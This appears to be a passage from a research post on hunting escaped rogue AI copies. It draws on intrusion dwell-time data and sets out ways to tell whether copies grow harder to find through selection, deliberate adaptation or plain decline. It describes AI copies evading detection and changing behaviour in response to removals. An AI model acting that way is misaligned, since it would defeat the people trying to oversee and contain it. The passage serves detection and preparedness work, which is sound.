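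However, ransomware accounts for some of the fall in dwell time. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves because they lock a company's files and demand payment. In 2021, they typically did so within about four days. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* reports that ransomware rose from 14% of Mandiant's investigations in 2019 to 25% in 2020.

Suppose the median time to discovery is four days for ransomware and 100 days for other break-ins, and that each kind has a constant daily chance of discovery. Raising ransomware's share of break-ins from 14% to 25% would then lower the overall median from 78 days to 58, a fall of about a quarter. The real median more than halved that year, from 56 days to 24, so the growth in ransomware probably explains only part of the drop.

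A deeper problem is that the median includes only intruders whom somebody eventually finds, so better hiding can make dwell time look shorter. Suppose ten break-ins last 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 200, 300, 400 and 400 days, for a median of 25. If the four longest-lasting intruders hid so well that nobody ever found them, the median would fall to 10.

The quietest intruders still go undetected for a long time. In 2025, the median dwell time, or time before detection, was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Break-ins involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for keeping access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. If a rogue AI's copies had a median dwell time of 122 days, the removal rate would be about 0.04 per week, far below the 0.15 assumed for evasive copies in the earlier model.

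Mandiant offers two explanations for the recent rise in the median. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, says it probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences, while the report itself cites the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, and financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. This shift could have raised the median even if no group had become better at hiding.

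### Telling selection, directed change and decline apart

Hunters of rogue AI would need to know more than how many copies they were finding and how quickly. These observations would help separate the possible explanations for a fall in finds:

| Observation | Plain decline | Selection | Directed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies found in random inspections | Fall as fast as other finds | Fall more slowly, or rise | Fall more slowly, or rise |
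| New copies tested against an old detector | As easy to find as before | Harder to find | Harder to find |
| Family tree of copies | Branches shrink at similar rates | Branches that were already evasive take over | Existing branches change their behaviour |
| Timing of any new evasion | None appears | Follows removals | Can come before most removals |
| Evasion where nobody hunts | Stays rare | Stays rare unless evasive copies move in | Can spread through shared warnings |

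Hunters keep improving their tools, so copies could become stealthier without becoming harder for the latest detector to find. Running last year's detector on new copies would show whether they hide better than last year's did. The new copies should come from random inspections where possible, because the usual hunting methods catch the ones that hide badly.

Selection can't be the whole explanation if the share of evasive copies rises faster than removal and replication could raise it. Suppose random inspections show that 10% of copies are evasive, and hunters then remove a fifth of the population before any copy replicates. Even if every removed copy was clumsy, the evasive share would rise only to 12.5%. If the next inspections show 40%, most of the increase must have another cause, such as learning or new arrivals.

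Captured instructions and notes could show how a copy became stealthier. A note that other copies had disappeared, followed by a new rule about file transfers, would suggest that the copy had changed its behavior in response. A new version with no ancestor among earlier copies would suggest that a person had released it, as Conficker's author did. The explanations can also combine, for example if one copy finds a way to avoid detection and its descendants then outlast the rest. With a good enough family tree, hunters could use the Price equation to separate the change due to selection from the change between parent copies and their descendants.

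All of these comparisons need a record from before the hunt, or at least from its early days. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in October, so security teams have some time to prepare. They could archive old detectors, keep the results of planted tests and store network logs for longer than the standard 90 days. Ninety days of logs is too short a record to show how a BRICKSTORM intruder first got in. Israel's laboratories could trace polio back to February 2013 only because they still had samples from then.
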